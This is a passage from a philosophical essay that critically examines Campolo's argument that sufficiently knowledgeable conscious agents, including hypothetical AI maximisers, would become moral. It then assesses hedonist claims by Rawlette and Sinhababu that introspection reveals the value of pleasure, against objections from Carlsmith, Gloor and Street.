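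| The agent notices that pleasant and unpleasant feelings drive its behaviour | An argument that perception, reasoning and action all take place in consciousness, where the agent can compare them |
| It learns that other beings have such feelings too | Ordinary knowledge of other minds |
| Other beings' feelings then affect what it does | "Suggested" by a thought experiment |
| Feelings come to seem more important than anything else, whoever has them | Partly "self-evident", partly by ruling out alternatives |

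The early steps are plausible. An animal that misjudges the thickness of ice will fall in, and one that learns to test the ice first will do better. An agent that receives rewards for believing falsehoods could exist, but Campolo reasonably thinks that nobody is likely to find or build one.

One problem with the argument is that it uses "better" in two senses. Argh learns that one stone is better for making a tool, and because good tools bring him food, he learns from reward to act on knowledge of this kind. In the later steps, he must act on the knowledge that one outcome is better than another regardless of his task. Suppose he learns that a stranger is hungry and that half of Argh's meat would end the hunger. He now knows which action is better for feeding the stranger, but he hasn't learned from past rewards to take up that task.

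Campolo's wording makes this problem harder to avoid. He concludes that agents with enough knowledge act rationally, except when this directly interferes with reward or with something else they have an incentive to do. Giving away the meat interferes with Argh's reward, so it falls under this exception. The exception also covers many other acts that distinguish a moral agent from a clever selfish one, because they require the agent to give something up. Campolo holds that moral action eventually takes priority over everything else, but this priority has to come from the last two steps in the table.

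### The two buttons

Suppose you know that you will soon suffer terribly unless you push a button. You can think about it for as long as you like, without any fear, and you know that you wouldn't look back on the suffering as worthwhile. Presumably you would push the button. Now suppose that pushing it would spare someone else. You have no idea who it is, and whatever you do, you won't feel guilt, empathy or sadistic pleasure. Would you still push it?

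Campolo hopes that you do. He points out that you weren't in pain or overcome by emotion in either case. You thought about a future experience and concluded that it would be better to prevent it. He thinks this suggests that extreme suffering seems important no matter who experiences it, and that a rational machine could in theory make the same judgement. He doesn't claim that the case proves anything.

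The choice to push the second button is evidence about the readers who make it, most of whom are human beings with ordinary upbringings. Removing their emotions at the moment of choice doesn't undo the effects those emotions have already had on them. A man who grew up tipping waiters will leave a tip in a foreign town he'll never see again, perhaps without feeling anything in particular. Similarly, a reader may push the second button calmly because years of sympathy have made him want to prevent the suffering of strangers. Another agent could know just as much about suffering without ever having acquired that want.

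Campolo may well be right that the two decisions involve the same kind of reasoning, but an agent can use the same reasoning for opposite goals. A general who knows what hunger does to soldiers can use that knowledge to feed his own army and starve the enemy's. An agent that reasons equally well about its own suffering and a stranger's might likewise want to prevent only its own.

Pushing the buttons also requires no sacrifice. Even slight concern for strangers is enough to make you push the second one, so the case can't show that suffering takes priority over the other things an agent wants. If each push cost a month's wages, many people who would pay to spare themselves would at least hesitate to pay to spare a stranger.

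### Could something else matter more?

To support the last step, Campolo argues that it is implausible that agents who know far more than we do would agree that feelings are irrelevant and something else entirely matters. Human intelligence is fairly general and open-ended, so he would expect some philosopher to have made a convincing case for such a view if there were one. He adds that most traditions treat good and bad experiences as important, including the religious ones, whose ideas of divine punishment and a peaceful afterlife would make no sense otherwise.

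This is reasonable evidence that feelings matter to people, but much weaker evidence that feelings matter most. Many religions teach that the torments of hell are bad and await those who disobey God, but that worshippers should obey him because he is God. Moore held that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either. All the people in this survey are also human, so their agreement may come from a shared origin.

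Campolo allows that better-informed agents might value something above the happiness and suffering we know. Humans may be capable of only a tiny fraction of possible experiences, and agents familiar with the rest might find some of them far more important. He expects such agents would still care about ordinary suffering and could explain these other experiences to us or let us have them. But an agent that cared about ordinary suffering might still sacrifice a great deal of human happiness for something it valued more.

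### Betting against nihilism

An agent might instead conclude that nothing matters. Campolo answers with an argument that he cautiously compares to one in Michael Huemer's "An Ontological Proof of Moral Realism" (2013). Huemer argued that if moral realism might be true, and we know some of what we ought to do if it is, then we already have a reason to do those things. Campolo uses this idea to predict that a rational agent that believes nothing matters will still act as if suffering matters, however unlikely it thinks that is. The agent will admit that it could be wrong, and by preventing suffering it loses nothing important if it is right and gains something important if suffering does matter.

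Some numbers show how this works. Say that an agent has a credence of 0.98 that nothing matters, 0.015 that suffering is bad, and 0.005 that suffering is good. It can prevent a certain amount of suffering, which is worth 100 units if suffering is bad and −100 if suffering is good. The expected value of preventing it is

0.98 × 0 + 0.015 × 100 − 0.005 × 100 = 1.

Doing nothing has an expected value of 0, so the agent prevents the suffering. Its large credence in nihilism doesn't change this choice. Even if the agent were 99.98 per cent sure that nothing matters, it would choose the same way as long as it found "suffering is bad" three times as likely as "suffering is good".

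But the wager depends on the three-to-one ratio and does not justify it. If the agent gives each of the last two views a credence of 0.01, the expected value of preventing the suffering falls to 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer either option. If it thinks "suffering is good" is more likely than "suffering is bad", the same reasoning implies that it should cause suffering.

Suppose the agent starts again from the original credences but moves 0.005 from nihilism to the view that what matters is finishing a certain temple, with stakes ten times as high. It has time to prevent the suffering or finish the temple, but not both. Preventing the suffering is still worth 1, but finishing the temple is worth 0.005 × 1,000 = 5. So the agent finishes the temple, even though it thinks it three times as likely that suffering is bad as that the temple matters.

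Campolo takes up rivals of this kind in a follow-up. He imagines a device that lets its user have anyone else's experiences, and asks what an agent with unlimited use of it would do. The agent would meet religious believers, but would find their evidence questionable and their gods' commands contradictory. It would also meet a philosopher who grounds ethics in the fact that some experiences feel better than others, and another who thinks nothing matters. Since it couldn't convincingly reject either philosopher, it would act on the first one's view. Campolo says this reasoning avoids the "many gods" objection, a standard objection to Pascal's wager, which is that there are many possible gods to bet on. In his view, nobody has an equally convincing case for increasing suffering, or for the claim that one must not relieve it.

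Campolo's answer is fair when the credences are equal, since few people see any reason to think that agony is good. But the wager now works only if the agent is persuaded by a separate argument that we can tell which experiences are valuable from how they feel. The answer also doesn't deal with the temple view, which doesn't have to be equally convincing. The agent's credence in that view would have to fall below 0.001 before the wager favored preventing the suffering, and the view's defenders could then raise the stakes again. It's also unclear what could justify saying that the temple has ten times the stakes, or any other number, because the two views share no unit of value.

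High stakes also help the case for altruism over egoism. Campolo considers an agent who can give up a little of his own wellbeing to benefit many others. The agent should refuse if only his own wellbeing matters, and accept if everyone's does. Campolo guesses that the second view would seem better grounded to an agent with Campolo's imaginary device. The wager can also favour the second view because it counts more beings and so has more at stake. But a view on which every tree matters too would have even more at stake, and few people would accept that as a reason to believe it.

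The wager also assumes that the agent is trying to do what matters, if anything does. Even if nihilism is true, someone who enjoys idleness loses his idle afternoons by helping others. Campolo replies that this loss is not itself important. That is correct if nihilism is true, but a person who acts on what he enjoys, without asking whether it is important, still has no motive to take the bet. The philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill, who defends a related wager in "A Normativity Wager for Skeptics", suggests a possible source of that motive. She proposes that any biological agent able to represent value will be disposed to choose an option it sees as possibly valuable over one it sees as offering no value, if it thinks these are its only options. Whether she is right is an empirical question, and her proposal doesn't cover a hedonist who sees his idle afternoon as valuable.

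To take the bet, an agent must also be able to have degrees of belief about values. An earlier post, *free agents*, predicted that an agent which learns to reason under uncertainty will apply that reasoning to its own values, and so become morally uncertain. One reader was puzzled because, as the post described them, neither the agent's model of the world nor its utility function could represent that uncertainty. Ines and Karl couldn't represent it either until they treated "pain is bad" as a hypothesis, and even then the hypothesis affected their choices only if they cared whether it was true.

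### Would an agent keep a bias it understood?

The remaining possibility is that agents start with different biases, which lead them to views about what matters that no amount of learning can reconcile. Campolo thinks such agents would have to be strangely stubborn. Understanding why someone believes something sometimes changes our own view. He finds it highly implausible that two agents could have access to all of each other's experiences and reasoning without either changing its views much. One could even argue that agents who shared that much would be a single agent.

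Sharing experiences might well bring agents' values closer together, but the values they settle on could depend on who takes part. If nine cruel people and one kind person pooled all their experiences, they might well agree on something fairly cruel. They would have converged, but there is no obvious reason to say they had discovered a moral fact.

Campolo's other, more ingenious argument starts with an agent that fully understands its own mind and so might be able to exchange its biases for someone else's. If it keeps its own because they are better, then some biases are better than others, and the agents' views can be compared after all. If it thinks that no biases are better than any others, it should still admit that it may be wrong, and the wager applies again. He says the most plausible view on which some biases are better is the moral one, so the agent will choose biases that help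 it act morally.

The first half of this argument confuses what is better by an agent's own values with what is better to a neutral judge. Suppose a mother knows that hormones and habit made her love her daughter more than the girl next door, and someone offers her a pill that would make her love the other girl more instead. She refuses because she loves her daughter and taking the pill would be bad for her daughter. She needn't think that a neutral judge would rank her daughter above the neighbour's. The neighbour can refuse the same kind of pill for the same kind of reason. Neither woman contradicts herself, and both can understand exactly where their feelings came from. The second half of the argument depends on the wager, so it has all the same difficulties about credences and stakes.

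### The conscious paperclip maximiser

Campolo tests his thesis on a machine he calls Clipponscious, which is conscious and wants only to make paperclips. He thinks it can stay that way only if its knowledge is limited. It may not know enough about feelings and other minds, or may not realise that it could be wrong about paperclips, or may not know how to change its own future behaviour. He says that if it learned all of this, it would eventually stop, even if it really liked paperclips.

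A reader replied with the example of a machine that collects stamps. It has a perfectly accurate model of reality, predicts how many stamps each possible action would produce, and takes the action that produces the most. By construction, it knows every moral fact, including that stamps aren't particularly important. It also knows how to modify itself and how many stamps each modification would produce. The reader thought that Campolo's argument about biases is circular because it assumes the machine would choose its biases by what is moral, when the machine would choose them by the biases it already has.

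Campolo answered that the stamp collector, as described, isn't a conscious agent. He doubted whether it makes sense to say that such a machine thinks something is important, since it produces stamps either way. If it were a conscious agent in his sense, it would eventually ask whether anything was worth doing, and the argument would apply. He added that if he is wrong, he most likely made the mistake in how he divided conscious agents from everything else.

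The difficulty seems to be that a being might feel pain intensely and still be unable to revise its final goals by reasoning, because feeling and goal revision are different capacities. In the follow-up, Campolo states more directly that his argument needs an agent whose reasoning about what to do can affect its actions and isn't restricted to particular topics or goals. An agent whose actions respond only to reasoning about how to make paperclips fails this condition, even if some other part of it has recognised that people matter more. He also excludes agents that recognise what is important but never act on it.

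Under these conditions, consciousness matters less than it did at the start. Campolo suggests that an unconscious AI could learn about feelings by building a trustworthy conscious AI and asking it to report on them. But the conditions also exclude many of the agents that seemed most likely to resist convergence. The remaining agents can revise their goals by reasoning and are motivated at least somewhat by what they conclude, so the only remaining question is what they will conclude.

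Campolo thinks the argument rests on the claim that nobody could know everything about valence and still think a world of happy, flourishing people is worse than an otherwise identical world where everyone is always depressed. This is hard to deny, but even Clipponscious could accept it. It might prefer the happier of two worlds with equally many paperclips, yet still melt down any hospital to make one more paperclip. The comparison shows that happiness can break a tie, but the thesis requires happiness to outweigh competing goals.

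### Cruel people, and the weaker claim

Campolo argues that people who behave cruelly are not counterexamples, because none of them has anything close to the knowledge a conscious agent could in theory acquire. He asks us to imagine the most immoral person we can living through a week of the worst experiences any human has ever had, one after another, and asks whether that person would behave as before. He also asks what the person would do after a week without antisocial tendencies, if they could then take a pill to stay that way.

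He might well change. But a week of the worst agony in human history could change almost anyone, and some people would come out of it terrified or unable to care about anything. Campolo can call the week an education because his definition of knowledge includes experience, but we would still need to know whether the man had learned that suffering matters or had been damaged. The pill is a clearer case, and the man might take it. But he would be choosing just after a week of different feelings, which may be why he takes it.

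The thesis is also hard to disprove as long as we can say that any agent who fails to become moral doesn't know enough yet. To test it, we would need a measure of "enough knowledge" that doesn't depend on how the agent behaves.

Campolo answers the complaint that his definitions are loose and his steps don't follow logically by saying that good predictions rarely follow logically. For example, someone who has seen ten white swans in a park should expect the next swan there to be white. That's true, but ten white swans in a London park are weak evidence about swans in Australia, many of which are black. Campolo's thesis similarly covers every conscious agent anywhere, while nearly all the agents we have watched reasoning about ethics belong to one species.

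He also suggests, more cautiously, that only some conscious agents may act morally once they know enough, because they come to think that doing good is important. Others never see that it is, or see it and don't care. This is far easier to believe, since some people do seem to help others because they think it matters. It would mean that conscious agents in general don't converge on the same values, but one could still try to build an AI of the first kind. Wolfhart Totschnig, a philosopher Campolo cites, similarly expects a superintelligence to adopt goals that make sense within its understanding of the world, but allows that these might be quite different from ours.

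In an earlier exchange, Campolo argued that some philosophers are already convinced that caring about conscious experience is the rational thing to do, so an algorithm that works roughly as their minds do should be at least somewhat moral. A reader objected that every ethical theory philosophers have produced so far is too vague, depends on its author's intuitions, or would be catastrophic if a powerful AI followed it to the letter. Campolo replied that an AI running such an algorithm wouldn't need much power, because it could write down its conclusions and people could learn from them.

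The existence of these philosophers doesn't show that knowledge made them moral. Their upbringing among people and their ordinary human sympathies may have determined which arguments they found convincing. Campolo says that he would be "very wrong" if knowledge never produced moral behaviour without something like empathy. He hopes experience with AI systems that have no built-in moral directives will eventually settle the matter.

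## Whether pleasure and pain reveal their own value

Campolo's argument depends on the claim, which he calls partly self-evident, that feelings matter more than anything else, whoever has them. Several philosophers have tried to explain how we could know at least part of this just by having feelings and paying attention to them. If they are right, Ines or Karl could get evidence about whether pain is bad from the pain of touching a hot stove.

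Conscious experience is the favourite candidate for a ground of value because valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience, seems to be both a fact and an evaluation. A toothache is part of the world, with causes that a dentist can treat. But the person who has it doesn't seem to need a further premise to conclude that it is bad, whereas someone who learns the depth of a lake would need one to conclude that the depth is good or bad. Valence would also fit the idea that reasoning agents converge on the same values, because any creature with pleasant and unpleasant experiences would have the evidence in its own mind, wherever it came from and however it was raised.

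### Goodness as a felt quality

In *Precis of The Feeling of Value*, a summary of her 2016 book, the philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette defends a view she calls analytic hedonism. Hedonists about value hold that only pleasant experiences are intrinsically good, meaning good because of what they are like and not because of their effects, and that only unpleasant experiences are intrinsically bad. Rawlette adds that this is true by definition. She thinks pleasant experiences share a felt quality, and that being intrinsically good means having that quality.

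In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things*, Rawlette distinguishes her view from the more common hedonist view that pleasure has a certain nature and that goodness supervenes on it. She thinks goodness is itself something we feel, so it does not supervene on pleasure's nature. She thinks we get the concept of goodness from that feeling, much as we get the concept of red from seeing red things. On her view, a being that had never felt pleasure or pain might still want things and seek them, but it would not understand what it means for something to justify wanting them.

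This is meant to close the gap between "is" and "ought". Rawlette imagines a scientist listing all the qualities in human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, the scientist finds two qualities that only the words "good" and "bad" describe. An accurate description of the mind would then already contain value terms. If so, "if a state is painful, it is bad" needs no more support than "if a man is a bachelor, he is unmarried". Rawlette disagrees with Hume, who found the vice of a murder in the onlooker's disapproval. For Rawlette, its badness lies in the victim's suffering, which is bad whether or not anyone disapproves.

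Moore's open question is an obvious problem for anyone who defines goodness. Rawlette answers that "Is pleasure good?" sounds open because "good" has several senses. A pleasure may have terrible effects or reveal a terrible character. She accepts that a torturer's pleasure is as good in itself as the equally intense pleasure of someone nursing an injured bird, but thinks the harm done by a taste for torture far outweighs it. She says the question no longer seems open once we restrict it to intrinsic goodness. If someone sincerely told us that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way, we would wonder whether they meant the same feelings we do.

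We probably would wonder whether the speaker understood the words, but a statement can raise that doubt without being false by definition. We would have the same doubt about someone who called torturing children for fun admirable in every way. Rawlette's test sentence is also extreme. A milder one, "This feels wonderful, but nothing is really good or bad", sounds gloomy but not confused. And many philosophers who know the difference between intrinsic and instrumental goodness still argue about whether every pleasure is intrinsically good. In her doctoral thesis, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (2008), written as Sharon Hewitt, Rawlette adds that we easily mistake the value of things we associate with pleasure for the value of pleasure itself. That could explain why people doubt the definition even if it is true, but it gives them no reason to accept it.

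The definition also requires that all pleasant experiences have something in common. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Rawlette for 80,000 Hours, found it counterintuitive that shame, jealousy and a burn all share one quality of badness. Rawlette replies that physical pain and intense sadness involve some of the same brain pathways, and that opiates relieve both pain and the distress of animals separated from their group. She also cites experiments by Michel Cabanac and others in which people rated very different pleasures and displeasures on one scale and then tended to choose whatever gave the highest total.

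This is evidence that valence is a real dimension of experience, but not very strong evidence for a single felt quality. One brain region can take part in many different processes. People can also say how much they would pay for a concert and for a pair of shoes, and choose accordingly, without finding any quality the two share.

### Sinhababu's reliability argument

Neil Sinhababu reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He thinks pleasure is goodness in the way that water is H2O. His case starts with an argument that would make most people sceptics about morality.

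Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, uses an episode from the *Odyssey* to show how deeply people disagree about morality. Telemachus hangs twelve servant women because they were insolent and slept with his mother's suitors. Nobody in the poem thinks these killings worth avenging, and the story still ends happily. Sinhababu argues that in any moral disagreement at least one side believes something false, so deep disagreement about slavery, sex, animals and genocide means that people hold a great many false moral beliefs. He concludes that the usual ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable, and that we should give up the beliefs we formed in those ways.

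Sinhababu thinks one way of forming moral beliefs is still reliable. This is phenomenal introspection, in which we attend to an experience and notice what it is like. Someone who looks at a lemon can tell that their experience of yellow is bright, even if the lemon is a hallucination. Sinhababu says that we can similarly tell that pleasure is good by attending to it. We can learn only about our experiences through introspection, so we can't use it to learn that promises are binding or that equality matters.

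In a later essay, Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, reduces the argument to three premises:

1. The reliability of a process is the probability that the beliefs it generates are true.
2. Phenomenal introspection is reliable in generating the belief that pleasure is good.
3. No other process is independently reliable in generating moral beliefs.

He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing. The word "independently" matters because some processes are only as reliable as their inputs. If you trust your grandmother's moral advice, for example, your beliefs will be true only if hers are.

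The scepticism behind the third premise depends on moral claims being objective. Two people can disagree about whether liquorice is delicious without either having a false belief, and some anti-realists would say something similar about ethics. Sinhababu openly sets these views aside. A moral realist can therefore use his argument to work out what is good, but it can't show someone like Street that anything is good independently of our attitudes.

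The disagreements also have to be about basic moral questions. Two doctors who both want to heal a patient but disagree about a drug don't disagree about morality. Sinhababu replies that people often choose their factual beliefs to suit their moral ones. People who already think men should rule will readily believe that women are less rational, and people who feel entitled to eat meat will readily believe that the animals hardly suffer. This is plausible, but he admits he can't say exactly how much disagreement the argument needs.

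He is equally suspicious of moral agreement. If every culture thinks that children should look after their elderly parents, that may be because parents teach morality to their children. The widespread agreement that pleasure is good needs an explanation too. Perhaps people observe its goodness when they introspect, or perhaps creatures who want pleasure almost inevitably call it good.

Sinhababu's argument also depends a lot on how we divide up the ways of forming beliefs. He treats ordinary moral intuition as one broad process and introspection as another. A critic could divide intuition further, for instance by separating the judgments of people who stand to gain from a verdict from those of people who don't. A conqueror who approves of slaughtering his neighbours, for example, usually stands to gain their land. If disinterested judgments turned out to agree much more often, widespread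 error among the others wouldn't discredit them. Sinhababu allows that there could be another reliable process of this kind, but thinks nobody has yet found evidence of one.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Sinhababu supports this premise by induction, arguing that since introspection is reliable about the brightness of yellow and the volume of sounds, it should also be reliable about the goodness of pleasure. He compares this to Galileo checking his telescope on distant objects on Earth before trusting what it showed around Jupiter.

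However, a high overall success rate can hide failure on a particular topic. In Sinhababu's illustration of reliability, a process generates 1,000 beliefs, of which 954 are true. If ten of the beliefs are about value, all ten could be among the 46 false ones, and the success rate would still be 95.4 per cent. Sinhababu makes the same point against philosophers who trust moral intuition because intuition works well in mathematics. Testimony is generally reliable, he says, but that is no reason to trust a compulsive gambler about the next spin of a roulette wheel. He could answer that disagreement shows intuition to be unreliable in ethics and that there is no comparable evidence against introspection, but this is true only if people who introspect agree that pleasure is good.

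Even if all three premises are true, they don't clearly show that pleasure is probably the *only* good. In the earlier paper, Sinhababu recommended doubting other values, not denying them, and the argument seems to support only doubt. When we learn that a process is unreliable, we should ignore its results and return to whatever credence we had without them. Suppose someone is certain that pleasure is good and considers ten other candidates, such as knowledge and friendship. If she gives each a credence of 0.2 and treats them as independent, the probability that none of them is good is 0.8^10, or about 0.11. Her credence in each would have to be below about 0.067 for pleasure to be more likely than not the only good. The unreliability of moral intuition doesn't justify credences that low, though a preference for simple theories might.

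### People who look inward and disagree

Tranquilists introspect and don't find that pleasure is good in the sense Sinhababu needs. They hold that a mind with no craving to change its present state lacks nothing, so intense joy is no better in itself than calm contentment. They agree that suffering is bad, and they enjoy a good meal like anyone else, but when they attend to the enjoyment they don't find that the world would be worse with calm in its place.

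To explain why some people think certain pleasures are bad, Sinhababu says that someone brought up to feel disgust or guilt about sex may judge sexual pleasure bad because these feelings overpower their introspection. But tranquilists aren't disgusted by pleasure, so this doesn't explain their view. A hedonist could say instead that contentment is itself a strong pleasure, or that tranquilists have confused the absence of craving with the presence of value. Either suggestion may be right, but each needs an argument. By Sinhababu's own standard, disagreement among people using the same method is a reason to doubt the method.

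Rawlette's own introspection doesn't entirely support her view. She told 80,000 Hours that any doubt she has about hedonism comes from a strong sense that truly caring for another person is valuable beyond the pleasure it brings to either of them. She suspects this sense is only a strong preference, because she can't explain how anyone could detect such a value.

Lukas Gloor, a moral anti-realist who has defended tranquilism, thinks hedonists conflate two claims when they say that pleasure is good. The first, which hardly anyone denies, is that pleasure is unobjectionable, other things being equal, and is often something we come to desire. The second is that we ought to pursue pleasure and try to maximise it, so that more is always better and anyone who disregards some pleasures is making a mistake. Gloor says introspection supports only the first claim, because the second is about how to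 act in every part of life, and nobody can learn that from a feeling.

He uses himself as an example. If he could live happily for millions of years but only after a lot of hard work, and nobody else's life was at stake, he would prefer a short and easy life. He doesn't suppose that hedonists who would choose the long life experience pleasure differently from him. He thinks they have built their own attitude to pleasure into their description of what it feels like.

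Gloor first took Rawlette to be positing a special, irreducible kind of value, and her defenders replied that he had misread her. She is a naturalist and denies that our feelings tell us about a realm of value beyond themselves. If goodness just is the felt quality, there is nothing else for introspection to miss. Gloor accepted the correction about naturalism but kept his objection, and he seems right to. If "intrinsically good" is only a name for a feeling, introspection does show that pleasure is intrinsically good, but we can still ask why anyone should pursue things with that name. Rawlette says that pleasure has a felt "ought-to-be-ness", which justifies our desire for it. A tranquilist enjoying her dinner will say that she finds it pleasant but doesn't find any such justification in the feeling.

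### Carlsmith's dilemma

Carlsmith's *Against Meta-Ethical Hedonism* (2022) makes the most systematic case against getting values from introspection. He considers the claim that our knowledge of pleasure's value is uniquely secure because we are "directly acquainted" with our own experiences. He has doubts about direct acquaintance, and illusionists, who think that experience lacks the special felt properties it seems to have, would reject it altogether. But he grants it for the sake of argument, and also grants that pleasure has a distinctive feel.

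His example is a physicist called Phoebe, who has written that she never wants to live in an experience machine, a device that supplies pleasant but illusory experiences. Her neighbour Allan, a convinced hedonist, drugs her and puts her in one anyway. She now feels more pleasure than before. Another neighbour, Wendell, sees this and is sure that Allan has wronged her. Wendell is equally sure that the pleasure of his hot bath is good. A hedonist has to explain why Wendell should trust his judgment about the bath but not the one about Phoebe.

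Carlsmith first supposes that the hedonist is a non-naturalist, who thinks goodness is something over and above the pleasure itself. By "natural" he means anything that a pure description of the world would include, so pleasure counts as natural even if consciousness isn't physical. On the standard non-naturalist view, goodness has no effects. If eating bricks were good instead of pleasure, or if goodness didn't exist, everyone would still have the same feelings and make the same moral judgments. It is then hard to see how those judgments could be evidence about goodness.

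Direct acquaintance with pleasure doesn't show us that it is valuable, because pleasure is one more natural thing. Carlsmith imagines a nihilist who agrees that pleasure feels good and that nobody can be wrong about how it feels. The nihilist accepts "feels good" as a description of an experience, but still sees no reason to think that anyone ought to promote pleasure.

The hedonist could answer that acquaintance with pleasure also acquaints us with its goodness, as acquaintance with yellow acquaints us with its brightness. But brightness is part of how yellow looks, whereas for a non-naturalist, goodness is a separate property that supervenes on how pleasure feels. On that view, feeling pleasure doesn't acquaint us with its goodness.

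Some non-naturalists appeal to a different faculty, rational intuition, which is supposed to give us knowledge of non-natural facts. But if we have such a faculty, Wendell can also use it to see that Allan wronged Phoebe, and pleasure loses its privileged position. A hedonist who insists that we perceive non-natural goodness must also say that goodness affects what we think. Carlsmith points out that this conflicts with the usual scientific explanation of people's judgments and plausibly implies predictions about the moral views of aliens and superintelligent AI systems. The hedonist would then have a testable theory of value convergence, but one much bolder than the claim that we know how our own experiences feel.

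Naturalists don't face this difficulty, because if goodness is a natural property, there is no special barrier to knowing about it. Carlsmith therefore makes a separate case against them. A naturalist needs to establish what the word "good" refers to, and then find out which things have that property. Carlsmith argues that acquaintance with pleasure doesn't show us what "good" refers to. Wendell learns from it that his bath is pleasant. To get him to give up his judgment about Phoebe, Rawlette must also convince him that "good" means "pleasant", and he isn't acquainted with that. He may have got his concept of goodness from early experiences of pleasure, but he can't confirm that hypothesis just by experiencing pleasure now.

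Carlsmith also suspects that the dispute between naturalists is partly about words. A naturalist hedonist and a nihilist agree that pleasant experiences exist and what they are like. If they disagree only about whether to call them "good", it's unclear why either should act differently once that question is settled.

Rawlette could still be right. She argues for her definition separately, and if it is correct, introspection tells us which experiences are good. But she can't support the definition by appealing to how secure introspection is, so until she has defended it on other grounds, her judgments about pleasure are no more secure than Wendell's judgment about Phoebe. Sinhababu partly concedes a similar point about his own view. Even if goodness is pleasure, he says, someone could know that pleasure was present without being in a position to know that goodness was. He fills this gap with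 a theory on which moral feelings such as hope and delight accurately represent whatever shares their pleasant character. The theory also supports his "universality argument" about what should please every possible moral perceiver, but it goes well beyond anything we notice when we attend to a pleasant taste.

Carlsmith has some sympathy for the idea that consciousness and value are connected. If consciousness isn't physical, it is mysterious how being conscious could be the reason we say "I am conscious." Most people believe it is, and whatever explains this might also explain how we could know about non-natural value. He calls this the mystery view. But the same unknown explanation might also cover our knowledge of mathematics, so he sees no reason why it should cover the value of pleasure but not Phoebe's right to decide about her own life.

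### Pain that people do not mind

Some patients say that they feel pain but don't mind it, a condition neurologists call pain asymbolia. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six people who had developed it after damage to one side of the brain. None had obvious loss of sensation, but they didn't pull away from painful stimuli on any part of the body, and they showed little or no distress. They also failed to react to threatening gestures, and five of the six ignored spoken threats. In every case the damage included the insula, a region of cortex folded deep inside the brain. People who have taken morphine or had a lobotomy may also say that they still feel pain but that it no longer bothers them.

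If these reports are accurate, what the patients still feel doesn't reveal its own badness to them. Rawlette can accept this, because she thinks ordinary pain includes both a bodily sensation, such as a sharp or dull feeling in the hand or foot, and a feeling of badness. She says the patients have kept the sensation but lost the feeling of badness, the only part that is bad in itself.

Anti-realists usually say that the patients have lost an attitude. Korsgaard argues that pain is less horrible if you can stop fighting it, which is why it helps to lie down. Lying down doesn't change the sensations, she reasons, so the horror can't lie in them alone. On this reading, pain is bad for the rest of us because we object to it, not because it comes with a separate feeling of badness that the patients have lost.

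Rawlette gives several arguments that explaining the badness of pain by behaviour, plans or bodily states leaves out something felt. People can pull away by reflex without consciously feeling pain, so its badness can't just be avoidance behaviour. Newborn babies seem to feel pain although they can't plan, so it can't be a conscious plan to avoid something. It can't be a bodily state either, she says, because people injected with adrenaline have become cheerful in one situation and irritable in another. (Later attempts to repeat the adrenaline experiment have had mixed results.) These arguments count against the cruder alternatives, but they don't count against the view that the badness of pain lies in an unreflective attitude, because a newborn who can't plan might still object to being pricked.

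She also describes the work of Paul Brand, a doctor whose leprosy patients injured their hands and feet because they couldn't feel pain there. Brand made gloves and socks with pressure sensors that warned the patients when they were harming themselves, but they often carried on regardless. His team then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, and the patients switched it off. Rawlette concludes that a useful danger signal has to be both felt and motivating, and that pain is such a signal. But someone who thinks that pain hurts because we want it to stop would also expect patients to ignore a neutral signal and switch off a painful one.

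The philosopher Colin Klein instead thinks that people with asymbolia have lost a general capacity to care about their own bodies, so their indifference tells us little about pain itself. This fits their failure to react to threats, but so does the view of Berthier and colleagues that the damage had cut sensory areas off from the brain's emotional systems. Klein's account is the hardest of the three for hedonists to accommodate. If a patient can have ordinary pain, with its usual felt character, and still not mind it, a hedonist has to say either that this pain isn't bad or that it is bad and the patient can't tell. All three accounts predict that patients will calmly say that the pain hurts but doesn't matter, so the observed behaviour doesn't settle which account is correct.

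### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street's objection starts with why we judge pain to be bad. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), she argues that natural selection has enormously influenced our values, and that moral realists have to explain how this influence is related to the moral truth. If it is unrelated, evolution could have led us to the truth only by an astonishing coincidence. If realists say instead that our ancestors survived because they could detect moral truths, Street replies that there is a better explanation. Creatures who treated injury as something to avoid left more descendants, whether or not injury was bad independently of what they thought.

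Pain seems to be the realist's best example, since it really is bad and an animal benefits from knowing this. Street asks what the realist means by "pain". If pain is a sensation that a creature unreflectively takes as a reason to make it stop, then an evaluative attitude is part of what pain is, and its badness depends on our attitudes, as anti-realists say. If pain is a sensation that we can identify without mentioning any attitude, then the realist faces the original dilemma again and has to explain why evolution led us to condemn this particular sensation, which happens to be the bad one.

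Sinhababu replies that Street hasn't considered pleasure and displeasure as felt tones, which belong to experience whatever we think of them. He also argues that selection favoured accurate introspection, because creatures needed to know what they were experiencing to form useful beliefs about their surroundings. On his view, the belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of this ability. If accurate introspection also shows that pleasure is good, we can trust this belief even though evolution didn't select for moral truth.

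An animal benefits from telling a burn from an itch. But if it knows how the burn feels and wants the feeling to stop, it is much less clear how it would also benefit from correctly judging that the burn is bad. That judgment may have been as useless to our ancestors as it was to the unfeeling scientists imagined at the start. If badness is part of what pain feels like, then anyone who reports the feeling accurately also reports its badness, and Sinhababu's reply works. But Carlsmith and Gloor dispute that badness is part of the feeling.

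Rawlette's definition gives her a more direct answer to Street. On her view, evolution determined which events feel bad to us. Burns and hunger feel bad because animals that enjoyed them would soon have died. But evolution didn't influence whether the feeling itself is bad, because it is bad by definition, just as bachelors are unmarried by definition, so there is no coincidence to explain. Street could accept this as an account of how Rawlette uses the word "bad" and still ask why the feeling gives a reason to act to anyone who doesn't already object to it.

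If selection attached bad feelings to harmful events, those feelings must influence behaviour. Ravneberg (2015), in a thesis that defends a similar kind of realism against evolutionary objections, therefore argues against epiphenomenalism, the view that experiences have causes but no effects. If epiphenomenalism were true, selection couldn't favour animals whose burns hurt over animals whose burns felt pleasant, as long as both pulled away equally fast. Ravneberg also argues that if painfulness and pleasurableness are moral facts, we should expect our moral intuitions to track the truth in some situations but not others. For example, our horror at seeing a child burn her hand would be responding to something that really is bad, while our disgust at a foreign marriage custom might not be. But this can help someone decide which intuitions to trust only if they already accept that painfulness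 is a moral fact.

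## Whether one being's suffering gives every agent a reason

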